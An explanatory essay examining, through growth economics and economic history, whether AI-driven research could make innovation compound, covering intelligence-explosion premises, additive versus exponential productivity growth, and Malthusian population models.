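# Linear, exponential and accelerating growth: what economic history says about the claim that AI will make innovation compound

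## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Economic growth is the rise in what an economy produces. Economists trace most of the long-run rise in output per person to new technology, meaning better machines, materials and methods that let the same number of people make more. For most of history this rise was too slow to notice within a lifetime. Over the past two centuries it became fast enough in the richer countries to double average incomes every generation or two. Some computer scientists, philosophers and economists now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the pace again, because AI may come to do the inventing.

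The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". A broader version of the argument concerns civilization as a whole. Human brains run no faster than they did thousands of years ago, and a researcher takes decades to train and then has only a few decades to work. On this view these facts have held innovation to a slow and steady pace, and AI will free it from them. The argument has four premises:

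1. Past innovation has advanced at a slow, roughly linear pace, adding a similar amount each year.
2. Human cognition and biology set that pace.
3. AI removes the limit, because the output of research (better AI) can itself do more research.
4. No other limit then takes over.

The conclusion is that civilization moves onto a continuously compounding path.

### Who argues for each premise

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the fullest case for the last three premises. They write that technological progress has been "driven and limited by the supply of skilled human researchers", while granting that institutions and culture matter too. AI that can do research adds to that supply. They estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year and AI's total cognitive labour about 25-fold a year. The second figure multiplies two computing trends,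 one for training AI models and one for running them, so it measures how much thinking AI does but not how much of that thinking is useful research. They calculate that a century of technological progress in ten years would require research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, it rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that the gains from agriculture, science and computers all compounded "without any ability of humans to reinvest technological dividends to increase their brain sizes". An AI could put its gains back into its own hardware and algorithms, so its growth should be steeper. This is the argument for one of Yudkowsky's three scenarios. In the least explosive of the three, each further gain in ability requires exponentially more computing,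 and self-improvement fizzles out.

Some people close to the industry think the third premise could soon come true. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports a scenario from the researcher Tom Davidson, in which a company runs thousands or millions of copies of an AI that matches a top scientist. Davidson thinks fewer than 100 people may be behind today's biggest AI advances. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that most of the staff of a leading AI laboratory will soon be AIs that "neither sleep nor eat". These forecasts are about AI research, which is a small part of all invention. The argument depends on premise 4 to extend them to faster progress in medicine, energy or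 construction.

That premise has critics even among people who expect very capable AI. *The Eternal Complement* (Asirvatham and Mokski, 2026) argues that ideas and the means of carrying them out are complements, so more of one raises the value of the other. If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories, factories and power systems can use them, the means of carrying them out become the scarce input. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes a similar point about barriers to implementation, and notes that economies have already added many researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that experiments take time and that research needs equipment and physical labour as well as thought. They expect these constraints to slow the acceleration but doubt that they would prevent a century of progress in a decade.

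Premise 1 has a different set of defenders, including the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote that "scientific progress is in fact linear". In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), Chollet pointed out that the number of scientists had grown exponentially for centuries while understanding, judged by its real impact, had grown by roughly equal steps. Chollet's explanation was that the first people in a field take the easy discoveries. To illustrate this, Chollet simulated 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort, and a line of researchers who each picked the best set their effort allowed. The first researcher collected 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called the decline exponential, although the first drop is 61% and the second only 21%, and said the model rested on no data. Windows on Theory's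 *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a blog reply to Chollet's views, argues that science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make better tools for science.

Chollet then applied the same reasoning to a self-improving AI and concluded that its rate of progress would decay towards zero unless its computing resources grew exponentially. With exponential growth in resources, its progress might be linear, or faster than linear if the resources grew fast enough. Chollet, a leading advocate of premise 1, therefore rejects the conclusion. Supporters of the conclusion don't rely on premise 1. Yudkowsky describes past discoveries as compounding, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their calculation that technology has been improving by a steady 1.25% a year, which is exponential growth.

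A linear past is not needed for AI to speed up progress, and it may even count against the idea, depending on why progress was linear. If the reason is that brains are fixed, more and faster minds would help. But if each discovery makes the next one harder, AI researchers would face the same rising difficulty as human ones.

### Output, productivity and ideas

"Progress" and "innovation" are too vague to test against historical data, so economists use narrower measures. The most familiar is GDP per person, which is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by the population. It measures average income well enough, but it can rise for reasons that have little to do with invention, such as firms buying more of the same machines.

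Total factor productivity (TFP), which is meant to isolate technology, is output per combined unit of labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). Statisticians calculate its growth indirectly, by subtracting the growth of inputs from the growth of output. Suppose output rises by 3% in a year, hours worked by 1% and the capital stock by 3%. Statisticians weight each input by its share of income, which in rich countries is roughly two-thirds for labour and one-third for capital. Combined inputs therefore rise by about 1.7%, and the remaining 1.3 percentage points are TFP growth. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it also includes measurement errors and changes in how well firms use their inputs.

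A central idea in growth theory is nonrivalry, which means that one person's use of an idea does not stop others from using it. Only one workshop can use a given lathe at a time, but any number can use the same method of hardening steel. Someone has to pay for a discovery only once, and its benefit grows with the number of people who apply it. A larger population can therefore make everyone in it more productive, since more people find more ideas and each idea is available to all. AI is only partly nonrival. A company can copy a trained model at almost no cost, but each running copy occupies computer chips that nothing else can use at the same time.

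### The growth exponent

In the simplest model, one number decides whether growth is linear, exponential or accelerating. Let A be the level of technology. Then

yearly gain = k × A^m

where k sets the overall speed and m, the growth exponent, describes how strongly the present level feeds into the next gain. At m = 0 the gain is the same every year whatever the level, so growth is linear. At m = 1 the gain is proportional to the level and growth is exponential. Above 1, a doubling of technology more than doubles the gain. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(m−1), which falls over time when m is below 1, stays constant at 1 and rises above 1.

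As an example, start from A = 1 and let technology grow at first by 2% a year, so that k = 0.02.

| Year | Linear (m = 0) | Exponential (m = 1) | Hyperbolic (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 3.00 | 7.39 | – |

After a century, the linear path has reached 3, and its growth rate has fallen from 2% to 0.67% a year. The exponential path has reached about 7.4 and still grows by 2% a year. The path with m = 2 goes to infinity at year 50, a kind of growth economists call hyperbolic. After ten years, the three paths differ by only a few percent, which is well within the error of most historical statistics, so a short record can look like any of them. In the intermediate case of m = ½, technology reaches 4 after a century, which is faster than linear growth,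 but its percentage growth rate still falls.

The infinity is partly a product of the mathematics, because the table treats growth as continuous, with every gain put to use the instant it appears. If gains arrive once a year instead, the path with m = 2 reaches about 18 in year 50 and about a million in year 57, which is still finite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord proves that no feedback loop whose rounds each take a fixed time can reach infinity at a finite date, however much each round adds. A loop could do so only if the time per round (the generation time) shrank towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

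Ord also warns that the shape of a growth curve can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Someone who calls the growth of scientific understanding linear and someone who calls it exponential may be measuring the same history on different scales. GDP and TFP have agreed units, which is a good reason to test the claim on them even though they measure invention imperfectly.

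### The idea production function

The growth exponent describes a path without explaining it. Older growth models did not explain it either: as *Could AI accelerate economic growth* notes, the standard neoclassical model simply assumes that technology improves exponentially. Later models derive the improvement from research. Their central equation is the idea production function:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

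- L is research labour, the number of people (or machines) looking for new ideas.
- A is existing technology, the stock of ideas found so far.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive research is in general.
- λ (lambda) is how much research output rises with more researchers. At 1, twice the researchers produce twice the ideas. Below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, at which a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up research only about thirtyfold.
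- φ (phi) is how much existing technology helps or hinders the search. Above 0, past discoveries make new ones easier, as microscopes did for biology. Below 0, the easy finds have gone and each new one takes more work.

With a fixed number of researchers, φ has the same role as the growth exponent m. A value of 1 would give steady exponential growth. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls unless research labour keeps growing. Human biology has limited how fast that labour can grow, because people have been its only source.

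The first three premises can be written in these symbols. Premise 1 is that m was near 0 in the past, and premise 2 attributes this to the supply and abilities of the people who make up L. Under premise 3, L is no longer a count of people but a product of technology, so a rise in A raises L, which raises A again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds it plausible that such a loop could make AI progress faster and faster through software alone, without new hardware. If research labour grows in proportion to technology, the loop accelerates when λ + φ > 1. Premise 4 has no symbol because the equation has no term for experiments, energy or permits.

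The outcome also depends on how AI enters the equation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (2024) models AI as augmenting research, increasing the effective number of researchers, or making innovation easier more generally. In simulations based on United States data, AI alone might not be enough to keep the growth of ideas accelerating indefinitely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) model AI as condensing existing knowledge, which human brains then recombine into new ideas. Over a middle range of knowledge, faster AI slows innovation in their model because it filters out information that would later have proved valuable. AI that only assists researchers therefore doesn't satisfy premise 3, which requires AI that counts as research labour.

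### Two readings of "compounding"

The word "compounding" in the conclusion can mean exponential or accelerating growth. Strictly, it means exponential growth, a constant percentage each year, perhaps at a higher rate than before, which requires a growth exponent of 1. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year and held it there, output would double in about 7 years instead of about 35. Writing about AI commonly uses the word more loosely to mean growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, which requires an exponent above 1 or something else that keeps raising the rate.

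In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford describes accelerating growth followed by exponential growth. If machines do all the work, output depends only on technology and capital, and the economy "grows unconstrained by population or any biological limits". The growth rate rises while technology improves. Once technology reaches the best that physics allows, the growth rate stops rising, but output keeps growing at a constant percentage rate for as long as the economy can accumulate capital. Ord describes a similar sequence for AI capabilities: slow exponential growth at human speed, rising growth rates as machines take over the research, faster exponential growth, and finally a plateau. While growth rates are rising, an observer could easily mistake a one-time shift to faster exponential growth for permanent acceleration.

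Ord points out that AI could make research run ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. If progress were linear, a tenfold speedup would make the line steeper but keep it straight. People would see a decade of change at the old pace every year, but progress would still not compound.

On the strict reading, part of the conclusion is already true. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, which is compounding by definition. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* says the leading economies have settled onto a steady growth path, with a growing number of researchers offsetting diminishing returns to research. If the claim is about GDP per person, AI would have to raise the growth rate, or set it rising, to change the pattern. If it is about TFP, past growth may have been linear,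 though economists dispute this, and a move to steady exponential growth would be a real change.

The premises also call for different kinds of evidence, from productivity statistics to the history of population and the economics of automation.

| Part of the argument | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: a slow, linear past | Does productivity grow by addition or by multiplication?; Population growth and invention before the twentieth century; One long acceleration or a few separate jumps? |
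| Premise 2: human biology set the pace | Population growth and invention before the twentieth century; Why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century; Human minds and lifespans as limits on invention; Limits other than human minds |
| Premise 3: AI turns research into research labour | Can AI research replace population growth in the feedback loop? |
| Premise 4: no other limit takes over | Limits other than human minds; Tasks that stay slow and hold back growth |
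| Conclusion: a compounding path | How a change in the growth path would show, and whether it has begun; What the evidence supports |

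## Does productivity grow by addition or by multiplication?

The best statistical support for premise 1 comes from Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022). Growth models since the 1950s have mostly assumed that TFP grows exponentially. Philippon argued that it grows by roughly the same amount each year, because new ideas add to the stock of knowledge without multiplying it.

The disagreement comes down to two equations. In the additive model, TFP next year is

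A(t+1) = A(t) + b

and in the exponential model it is

A(t+1) = A(t) × (1 + g)

The first has a growth exponent of 0 and the second an exponent of 1. Neither b nor g is likely to stay fixed for a century, so Philippon lets both drift, with each year's value equal to the previous year's plus a small random change. A further random term covers temporary shocks and measurement errors.

In an additive model of the United States since the Second World War, TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.025 every year. Growth therefore falls from 2.5% at first to 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP reaches 2, and to 1% after 60 years, which is close to the actual figure. Philippon fitted the additive and exponential models to the years 1947–1983 and projected them to 2019. Actual TFP stayed near the additive model's straight line and fell far below the exponential curve. In the additive model the yearly gain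 never shrank, so there is no need to look for a cause of this shortfall, which economists usually call the productivity slowdown.

### The test on American data

Short records of the two kinds of growth look alike, so Philippon (2023) asked in a revised version of the paper how often an exponential economy would look this linear by luck. On American data for 1947–2019, the typical error of a ten-year forecast was 4.7% of average TFP for the additive model and 6.4% for the exponential one. At twenty years the errors were 6.9% and 11.2%. Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential, with the same average and volatility as in the United States. The additive model's error was lower by at least 1.5 percentage points in about 2% of them, and in about 4% of those in which growth slowed down, as it did in reality. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though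 it can't be ruled out.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, ran a longer test on American data for 1890–2022, excluding the war years 1942–1946. For each starting year, they estimated each model's current trend from the data up to that year and derived a probability distribution for TFP ten years later. A model scored well if it had given a high probability to the actual outcome. They started with a weight of 0.9 on the exponential model, then used the difference between the models' cumulative scores to shift weight from one to the other by Bayes' rule. They damped these shifts to a quarter of their normal strength, because the standard formula can put nearly all the weight on one model after a small run of luck.

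The weight on the additive model stayed near its starting value of 0.1 until about the 1970s. Growth before the First World War was too slow for any curvature to show. Then, around 1930, the yearly gain jumped, which neither model could have predicted. Robert Solow, who made the first well-known TFP estimates in 1957, had data only for 1909–1949, and the test barely moves the weights when run on just those years. From the 1970s the weight on the additive model rose, and apart from a dip in the 2000s it has stayed close to 1.

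This result is fairly robust. It held when Jones and colleagues allowed the exponential model two abrupt changes of trend and the additive model only one. They also compared only the central forecasts, in case the result came from the treatment of random shocks, which grow with the level of TFP in their exponential model but not in the additive one. The additive model's mean squared error was still lower, at 0.068 compared with 0.158 for the exponential model.

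The exponential model forecasts less accurately largely because it adjusts slowly when percentage growth falls. If both models start from a trend of 1.5% a year, the linear model forecasts total growth of 15% over ten years and the exponential model 16%. The larger errors come after a run of good years, when the exponential model projects a high percentage rate that does not last. The test is therefore the strongest evidence for a decline in the percentage growth of American TFP as its level has risen. Linear growth has that property, but so does every path with a growth exponent between 0 and 1.

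Jones and colleagues concede that they can reject the strong curvature of the exponential model but not models with weaker curvature. Suppose TFP starts at 1 and initially grows by 2.5% a year. After 70 years it reaches 2.75 on the additive path and 5.6 on the exponential one. With an exponent of ½ it reaches 3.5, which is closer to the additive path. Premise 1 requires an exponent "near 0", but the American evidence supports an exponent well below 1 more securely than one of exactly 0.

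Professional forecasts also fit the additive model better, except for some optimistic ones from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers in 2017–2021. Jones and colleagues tested this by converting ten-year productivity forecasts from the Council and from a regular survey of economists into forecasts of TFP. This is weak evidence, though, because forecasters who have watched growth slow down will naturally predict slower growth, whatever model they have in mind.

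### Evidence from other countries

The database behind the American figures covers 23 countries, nearly all of them rich. For 1950–2022, the additive model's typical ten-year error in the median country was 56% of the exponential model's, about the same ratio as in the United States. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, where the exponential model had smaller errors, and note that Irish GDP differs widely from Irish national income. But their table shows the exponential model with smaller errors in Greece and larger ones in Ireland. The entries for the two countries are probably swapped, since Philippon had also singled out Ireland in 2023 as a country where both models fit poorly.

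Fast-growing economies test the two models better because the predictions diverge sooner when growth is rapid. Taiwan's TFP rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, in a nearly straight line. Korea's path is also close to straight, and in both countries the weight on the additive model rises steadily. The evidence from China is ambiguous. Its TFP stagnated until about 1980, then climbed quickly, and its growth accelerated somewhat between 2000 and 2010. Jones and colleagues compare the change around 1980 to the American one around 1930, after which it took decades of data to tell the models apart.

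These cases are weaker evidence about invention than the American one. A country behind the technological frontier can grow fast by adopting methods already used elsewhere, and its percentage growth usually falls as the gap closes. That alone could make a straight line fit its history. Philippon similarly suggests that growth behind the frontier may be limited by how fast people learn and apply ideas, rather than by how fast new ones appear.

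The yearly gain in TFP fell after 1990 in the euro area and Japan. Measured in units of American TFP in 1947, it dropped from 0.037 to 0.016 in the euro area and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan, while in the United States it rose slightly, from 0.023 to 0.027. Growth in the euro area and Japan has therefore slowed even on the additive model, which predicts a constant yearly gain.

The claim has narrowed over successive versions. In 2022 Philippon wrote that TFP growth "is actually linear" across countries and time periods. In their February 2026 draft, Jones and colleagues still report strong evidence "across countries and time periods". In the abstract the National Bureau of Economic Research published in July 2026, they claim strong evidence only for the United States, and describe the international data as consistent with the additive model but not with the exponential one. They also now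 call American growth "conditionally additive", meaning that next year's expected gain, given the current trend, does not depend on the level of TFP, though the trend itself may change.

### The breaks of 1650, 1830 and 1930

Such changes of trend are central to the long-run version of the thesis. A single straight line can't describe several centuries, since extending the American line since 1930 backwards would bring TFP to zero early in the twentieth century. Philippon describes the technological frontier by three straight lines, each steeper than the last, starting around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The 2022 version dated the first two breaks more loosely, to the late 1600s and early 1800s. Before 1650 growth was close to zero. The table sets TFP in 1930 at 1, and its growth rates are each era's yearly gain divided by the level of TFP at the era's start and end.

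| Era | Yearly gain, as % of the 1930 level | TFP at start and end | Growth rate at start | Growth rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 4.18 | 1.0 to 4.8 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Within each era, productivity grows linearly, so its percentage growth rate falls. The rate rises only across eras, averaging about 0.3% a year in the first, 0.7% in the second and 1.7% in the third.

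The TFP database starts in 1890, so for earlier years Philippon used British GDP per person raised to the power of two-thirds. If income per person doubles, this proxy rises by 59%. The method relies on assumptions that Philippon calls "heroic": that hours worked per person stayed constant, that capital always received one third of income, and that the capital stock kept pace with technology as the standard growth model predicts. The assumption of constant hours is the most doubtful, because the British worked longer hours after 1770 and perhaps before, and the extra work appears in the proxy as better technology. That may be part of why the proxy starts rising in 1650, a century before the usual date for the industrial revolution.

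The size of the 1930 break also depends on Philippon's choice to treat Britain as the frontier before that year and the United States as the frontier after it. In the combined series, the yearly gain jumps ninefold. American figures alone show a smaller break, which a formal test dates to 1933. Jones and colleagues estimate that the American yearly gain rose from about 0.02 to about 0.07 of the 1890 level, or three and a half times. In their exponential model, the American trend rises only from about 1.5% a year to about 2%. Much of the apparent acceleration in the twentieth century thus comes from comparing a slower Britain with a faster America.

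Crawford's *Is growth linear, not exponential?* (The Roots of Progress), a reply to the first version of the paper, found the evidence for the twentieth century compelling but the long-run account incomplete. Philippon had suggested that breaks arrive at random, with a chance of roughly 0.5% to 1% each year. If growth over many centuries has been faster than exponential, as the best estimates indicate, the breaks should become larger and more frequent, and random arrivals at a fixed rate would not produce that pattern. Crawford also asked why computers had not caused a break, and whether the next break was late.

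The 2023 version goes some way towards an answer, by tying the size of each jump to the level of technology at the time:

expected gain next year = (1 − p) × b + p × A × ξ

Here p is the yearly chance that a new era begins, and ξ (xi) is the average size of the new yearly gain as a share of current TFP. The model is additive at p = 0 and exponential at p = 1. Philippon puts p at 1% or less. If p and ξ stay constant over the centuries, the occasional jumps still make expected TFP grow exponentially in the long run. With p at 1% and ξ at 2%, it grows by about 1% a year. Acceleration requires p or ξ to rise, and the historical values of ξ did rise, from 0.35% in 1650 to 0.94% in 1830 and 4.4% in 1930. The model doesn't explain that rise, so Crawford's objection still holds.

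Philippon links the breaks to general-purpose technologies, inventions such as electricity that are used across the whole economy. The 1930 break came decades after the main electrical inventions, when factories were using them on a large scale. If AI were another such technology, percentage growth would jump and then decline over the following decades.

### Linear in which unit?

The straight line depends on the unit, as Ord's warning about scales would suggest. TFP multiplies the contribution of labour and capital together. Many growth models use labour-augmenting technology instead, which multiplies only labour, so that a 10% improvement makes each worker count as 1.1 workers. In the standard model one can convert either measure into the other. With a capital share of one third,

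labour-augmenting technology = TFP^(1 / (1 − 1/3)) = TFP^1.5

Suppose TFP rises from 1 to 2.75 over 70 years in equal steps of 0.025. Labour-augmenting technology then rises from 1 to 4.6, and its yearly gain grows from 0.038 to 0.062. The growth exponent is therefore 0 for TFP and ⅓ for labour-augmenting technology, even though both describe the same history. Philippon acknowledges in a footnote that labour-augmenting technology curves upwards if TFP is linear. But its growth still isn't exponential, because a straight line raised to any fixed power has a percentage growth rate that falls towards zero.

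Output per hour also curves upwards. Better technology makes machines more profitable, so firms install more of them until the return drops back to its usual level. Workers benefit from both the technology and the extra machines. Output per hour ends up proportional to TFP^1.5, so its growth rate is one and a half times that of TFP. Philippon's projection from 1983 using the additive model tracked the later path of American output per hour, while the exponential model overshot it.

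Philippon calculated what the exponential and additive models would each have predicted in 2020 for American GDP in 2060, holding population constant. The exponential model predicts that GDP would double, with an error range of 1.6 to 2.6 times its starting level. The additive model predicts a rise of 59%, with a range of 42% to 76%. Under the additive model, living standards would still rise without limit, and by larger amounts each year, but the percentage growth rate would keep falling.

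In Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen raised two worries about relying on TFP. One is that GDP in advanced economies has looked exponential, at least until recently, even if TFP has not. Cowen read Philippon as suggesting, speculatively, that rising education had inflated GDP growth in the twentieth century and might not do so again. His other worry is that TFP may be a residual without much meaning, because it depends on where statisticians draw the line between innovation and investment. If more innovation now reaches firms inside the equipment they buy, statisticians may record it as capital. TFP growth would then look slower even if invention had not slowed, and an exponential path could look closer to a straight line.

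Cowen's second worry is hard to test with TFP data alone, but it is a reason to treat the straight line as a fact about TFP, which may not track the history of invention.

### Why ideas might add

Standard growth models produce exponential growth by assuming it at an earlier step. In one common type, technology advances through new varieties of product, and the number of new varieties within reach is proportional to the number that already exist. Philippon finds no good reason for this assumption. If instead each person has some chance of having a new idea, the flow of ideas depends on the number of people, not on how much they already know. With a constant population, technology then grows by addition.

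To compare the two models, Philippon imagines that the American break of 1930 had come 20 years earlier. In the exponential model, the head start multiplies everything that follows, so TFP in 2020 would have been 58% higher and output per hour twice as high. In the additive model, the head start adds a fixed amount, so TFP would have been 10% higher and GDP about 15% higher. Philippon calls the exponential result wildly implausible, but this is evidence only against an exponent of 1 or more. An exponent between 0 and 1 remains possible.

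In the idea production function, Philippon's account corresponds to φ = 0, where past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones. Jones and colleagues make the weaker claim that φ is "close to zero in the aggregate". With φ at or near 0, the large rise in the number of researchers since the 1930s should have produced larger yearly gains. If the gains stayed constant, either φ is negative or extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work. Jones and colleagues accept that the additive model does not explain why research productivity has fallen.

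The additive result is hard to use in the argument about AI. Premise 2 attributes the slow pace to a limited supply of human minds, but productivity has grown linearly since 1930 even though the number of researchers was growing fast.

### Exponential GDP from a constant flow of new goods

Even if inventors come up with a constant number of new things each year, GDP could still grow exponentially because of how statisticians measure it. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, starts from the fact that statisticians chain yearly growth rates into a real GDP series instead of measuring its level directly. They calculate each rate by comparing the quantities of goods in two neighbouring years at one common set of prices. An exponential GDP series therefore means only that the yearly growth rate stays similar, which can happen without any single product growing exponentially.

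In Horii's simplest example, one new medicine appears every period. Each costs 2 in its first period and 1 in its second, and after that it is free because generic copies are available. People use one unit of it in the first period, two in the second and three in every later one. At this period's prices, current output is worth 4, from one unit of the newest medicine at 2 and two units of the previous one at 1. At the same prices, last period's output is worth only 1, since the medicine that was new then now costs 1 and all the older ones are free. Measured growth is therefore 300%, and it stays there in every later period. But the total number of units people use rises by three each period, which is linear growth.

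In a second example, each medicine eradicates its disease within two periods and then disappears from the market. The economy always makes two units of medicine per period, but measured GDP grows by 50% a period because each new medicine costs more than the one that has just disappeared.

The percentages are so high because the examples compress a product's whole life into two or three periods. Horii's general model, with a constant population and φ equal to 0, gives ordinary growth rates, such as 2% a year, under three conditions. New goods must keep arriving, though their number per year can be constant. Each good must become cheaper or better with age relative to newer ones. And spending on very old goods must shrink to a limited share of the total. Measured GDP then grows at the average rate at which existing goods fall in price relative to the newest ones, weighted by how much people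 spend on each.

Horii argues that growth of this kind is mostly real, and measures it by how much more money people would need to be as well off with the old set of goods as with the new one. By that measure welfare can rise exponentially or even faster, since no sum of money in 1800 could have bought modern medicine. Official GDP captures only part of the benefit. The exception is when old goods lose their appeal only because tastes have changed. GDP can then keep growing while people's satisfaction, measured directly, stays the same.

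The same economy can therefore look linear if we count inventions, exponential if we measure GDP, and faster than exponential if we measure what the inventions are worth. This helps explain how Chollet could call scientific progress linear while incomes compounded. Horii's paper is theoretical, however, and the mechanism might account for a large or a small part of actual growth.

Horii's model also fits awkwardly with Philippon's evidence. Labour is the model's only input to production and its supply is fixed, so measured TFP, which statisticians calculate from GDP, would grow exponentially along with GDP. Philippon finds that TFP in the United States has grown linearly since 1930. A constant flow of new goods could explain the steady growth of GDP per person, but not the linear growth of TFP.

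## Population growth and invention before the twentieth century

Philippon's British proxy shows almost no technological progress before 1650, but it may miss some because he derived it from income per person. For most of history economies were Malthusian, meaning that better technology led to more people rather than a lasting rise in income per person. For those economies, population is therefore a better gauge of technology than income. World population grew about a hundredfold between 10,000 BC and 1500, and its growth rate rose over the long run, which is hard to reconcile with slow, linear progress in technology.

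### The Malthusian economy

The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who published the theory in 1798. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, reduce it to two conditions. Population grows faster when people are better off, and each additional worker adds less output than the one before, because the amount of land is fixed. Suppose a village adopts a better plough. Harvests rise, more children survive, and later generations divide the same fields among more workers. Income per person falls until the population stops growing, leaving the village with more people who live about as well as villagers did before the new plough.

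Medieval England went through the same process in reverse. Between 1300 and 1450 repeated plagues halved the population, and real wages rose substantially because the survivors had more land each. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen again. Wages and population in 1630 were almost exactly what they had been in 1300, so Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) infer in *When Did Growth Begin?* that productivity had barely changed. They estimate zero productivity growth before 1600, though very slow growth would fall within their margin of error. They also estimate that England's population took between 115 and 356 years to recover half of its loss after a plague, depending on whether they allow for changes in the number of days people worked.

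Ashraf and Galor tested the theory across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. A correlation between technology and population would not show which caused the other, so they compared countries by how long ago people there had taken up farming, in most cases before the year 1. An early start gave a society a lasting technological lead. Countries with 1% more years of farming had about 1.1% more people per square kilometre in 1500, but no measurable difference in income. The income estimates are sparse, so the test could have missed a small effect on income.

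### Kremer's model

Malthusian theory explains how technology determines population, but not where technology comes from. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer added that population also affects technology, because more people have more ideas. His model has three parts.

Output depends on technology (A), population (N) and a fixed amount of land. If landowners' share of output is one third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, then

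output = A × N^(2/3)

and income per person is A / N^(1/3). Doubling the population without improving technology raises output by 59% and cuts income per person by 21%.

Population rises when income is above the level at which births and deaths balance, and falls when income is below it. Economists often call this level subsistence, though it can be higher than bare survival requires. If we measure income in units of subsistence, population settles at

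N = A^3

A doubling of technology therefore supports eight times as many people. For small changes, population grows three times as fast as technology.

The last part concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Because ideas are nonrival, the pace of progress depends on the total number of inventors. Kremer also assumes at first that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. This gives

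growth rate of technology = g × N

where g is inventiveness per person. In the idea production function, it corresponds to λ = 1 and φ = 1. Since population grows three times as fast as technology,

growth rate of population = 3g × N

The model thus predicts that the growth rate of population is proportional to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If population takes 1,000 years to grow from 100 million to 200 million, it takes another 500 to reach 400 million and another 250 to reach 800 million. All the remaining doublings would fit into the next 250 years, at the end of which the formula gives an infinite population. This is hyperbolic growth, with a growth exponent of 2.

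Three electrical engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a similar equation to population data in 1960 and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population never becomes infinite, because it can't adjust instantly. As technology improves faster, population growth falls behind, incomes rise, and richer people eventually have fewer children.

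The model doesn't imply that large countries are richer than small ones. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but Belgians can use inventions from everywhere. China and India are harder for the model to explain, since both had enormous populations and, for long periods, low research output per person. Kremer suggests that poverty may have held their inventors back, and asks whether this could reverse the model's prediction. With land's share at one third, a sudden increase in population would slow invention only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. In the model, this problem disappears in the long run, because population grows only in response to better technology, and income per person stays the same.

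### Fixed additions to technology can still accelerate

Kremer assumes that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage, which builds in exponential growth when population is constant. Philippon's additive model, with φ = 0, does not build in exponential growth, but even in that model, growth accelerates if the economy is Malthusian.

If each person adds the same amount to technology, the yearly gain is g × N. But population depends on technology, and N = A^3, so

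yearly gain in technology = g × A^3

The table starts with 1 million people, whose inventions raise technology by 0.01% a year.

| Technology | Population (millions) | Yearly gain in technology | Yearly gain per million people | Growth rate of technology | Growth rate of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0.0064 | 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.48% |

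The gain per million people stays constant, because people don't become more inventive and earlier discoveries don't help them make new ones. Technology still grows faster and faster, because each improvement allows more inventors to be fed. The growth exponent in this economy is 3, compared with 0 if the number of inventors were fixed.

Invention per head can therefore be linear while overall growth accelerates, and premise 1 needs to specify which it means. Philippon's straight line since 1930 comes from a period when better technology no longer increased the population in this way. It doesn't show whether progress was linear when it did, even if ideas have always been additive.

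The acceleration doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. With φ = 0 and a land share of one third, the growth rate of population rises with N^(2/3), so doubling the population raises the growth rate by 59% instead of 100%. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's share was about one half in preindustrial England. At that share, doubling technology supports only four times as many people, but the growth rate still rises, roughly with the square root of population.

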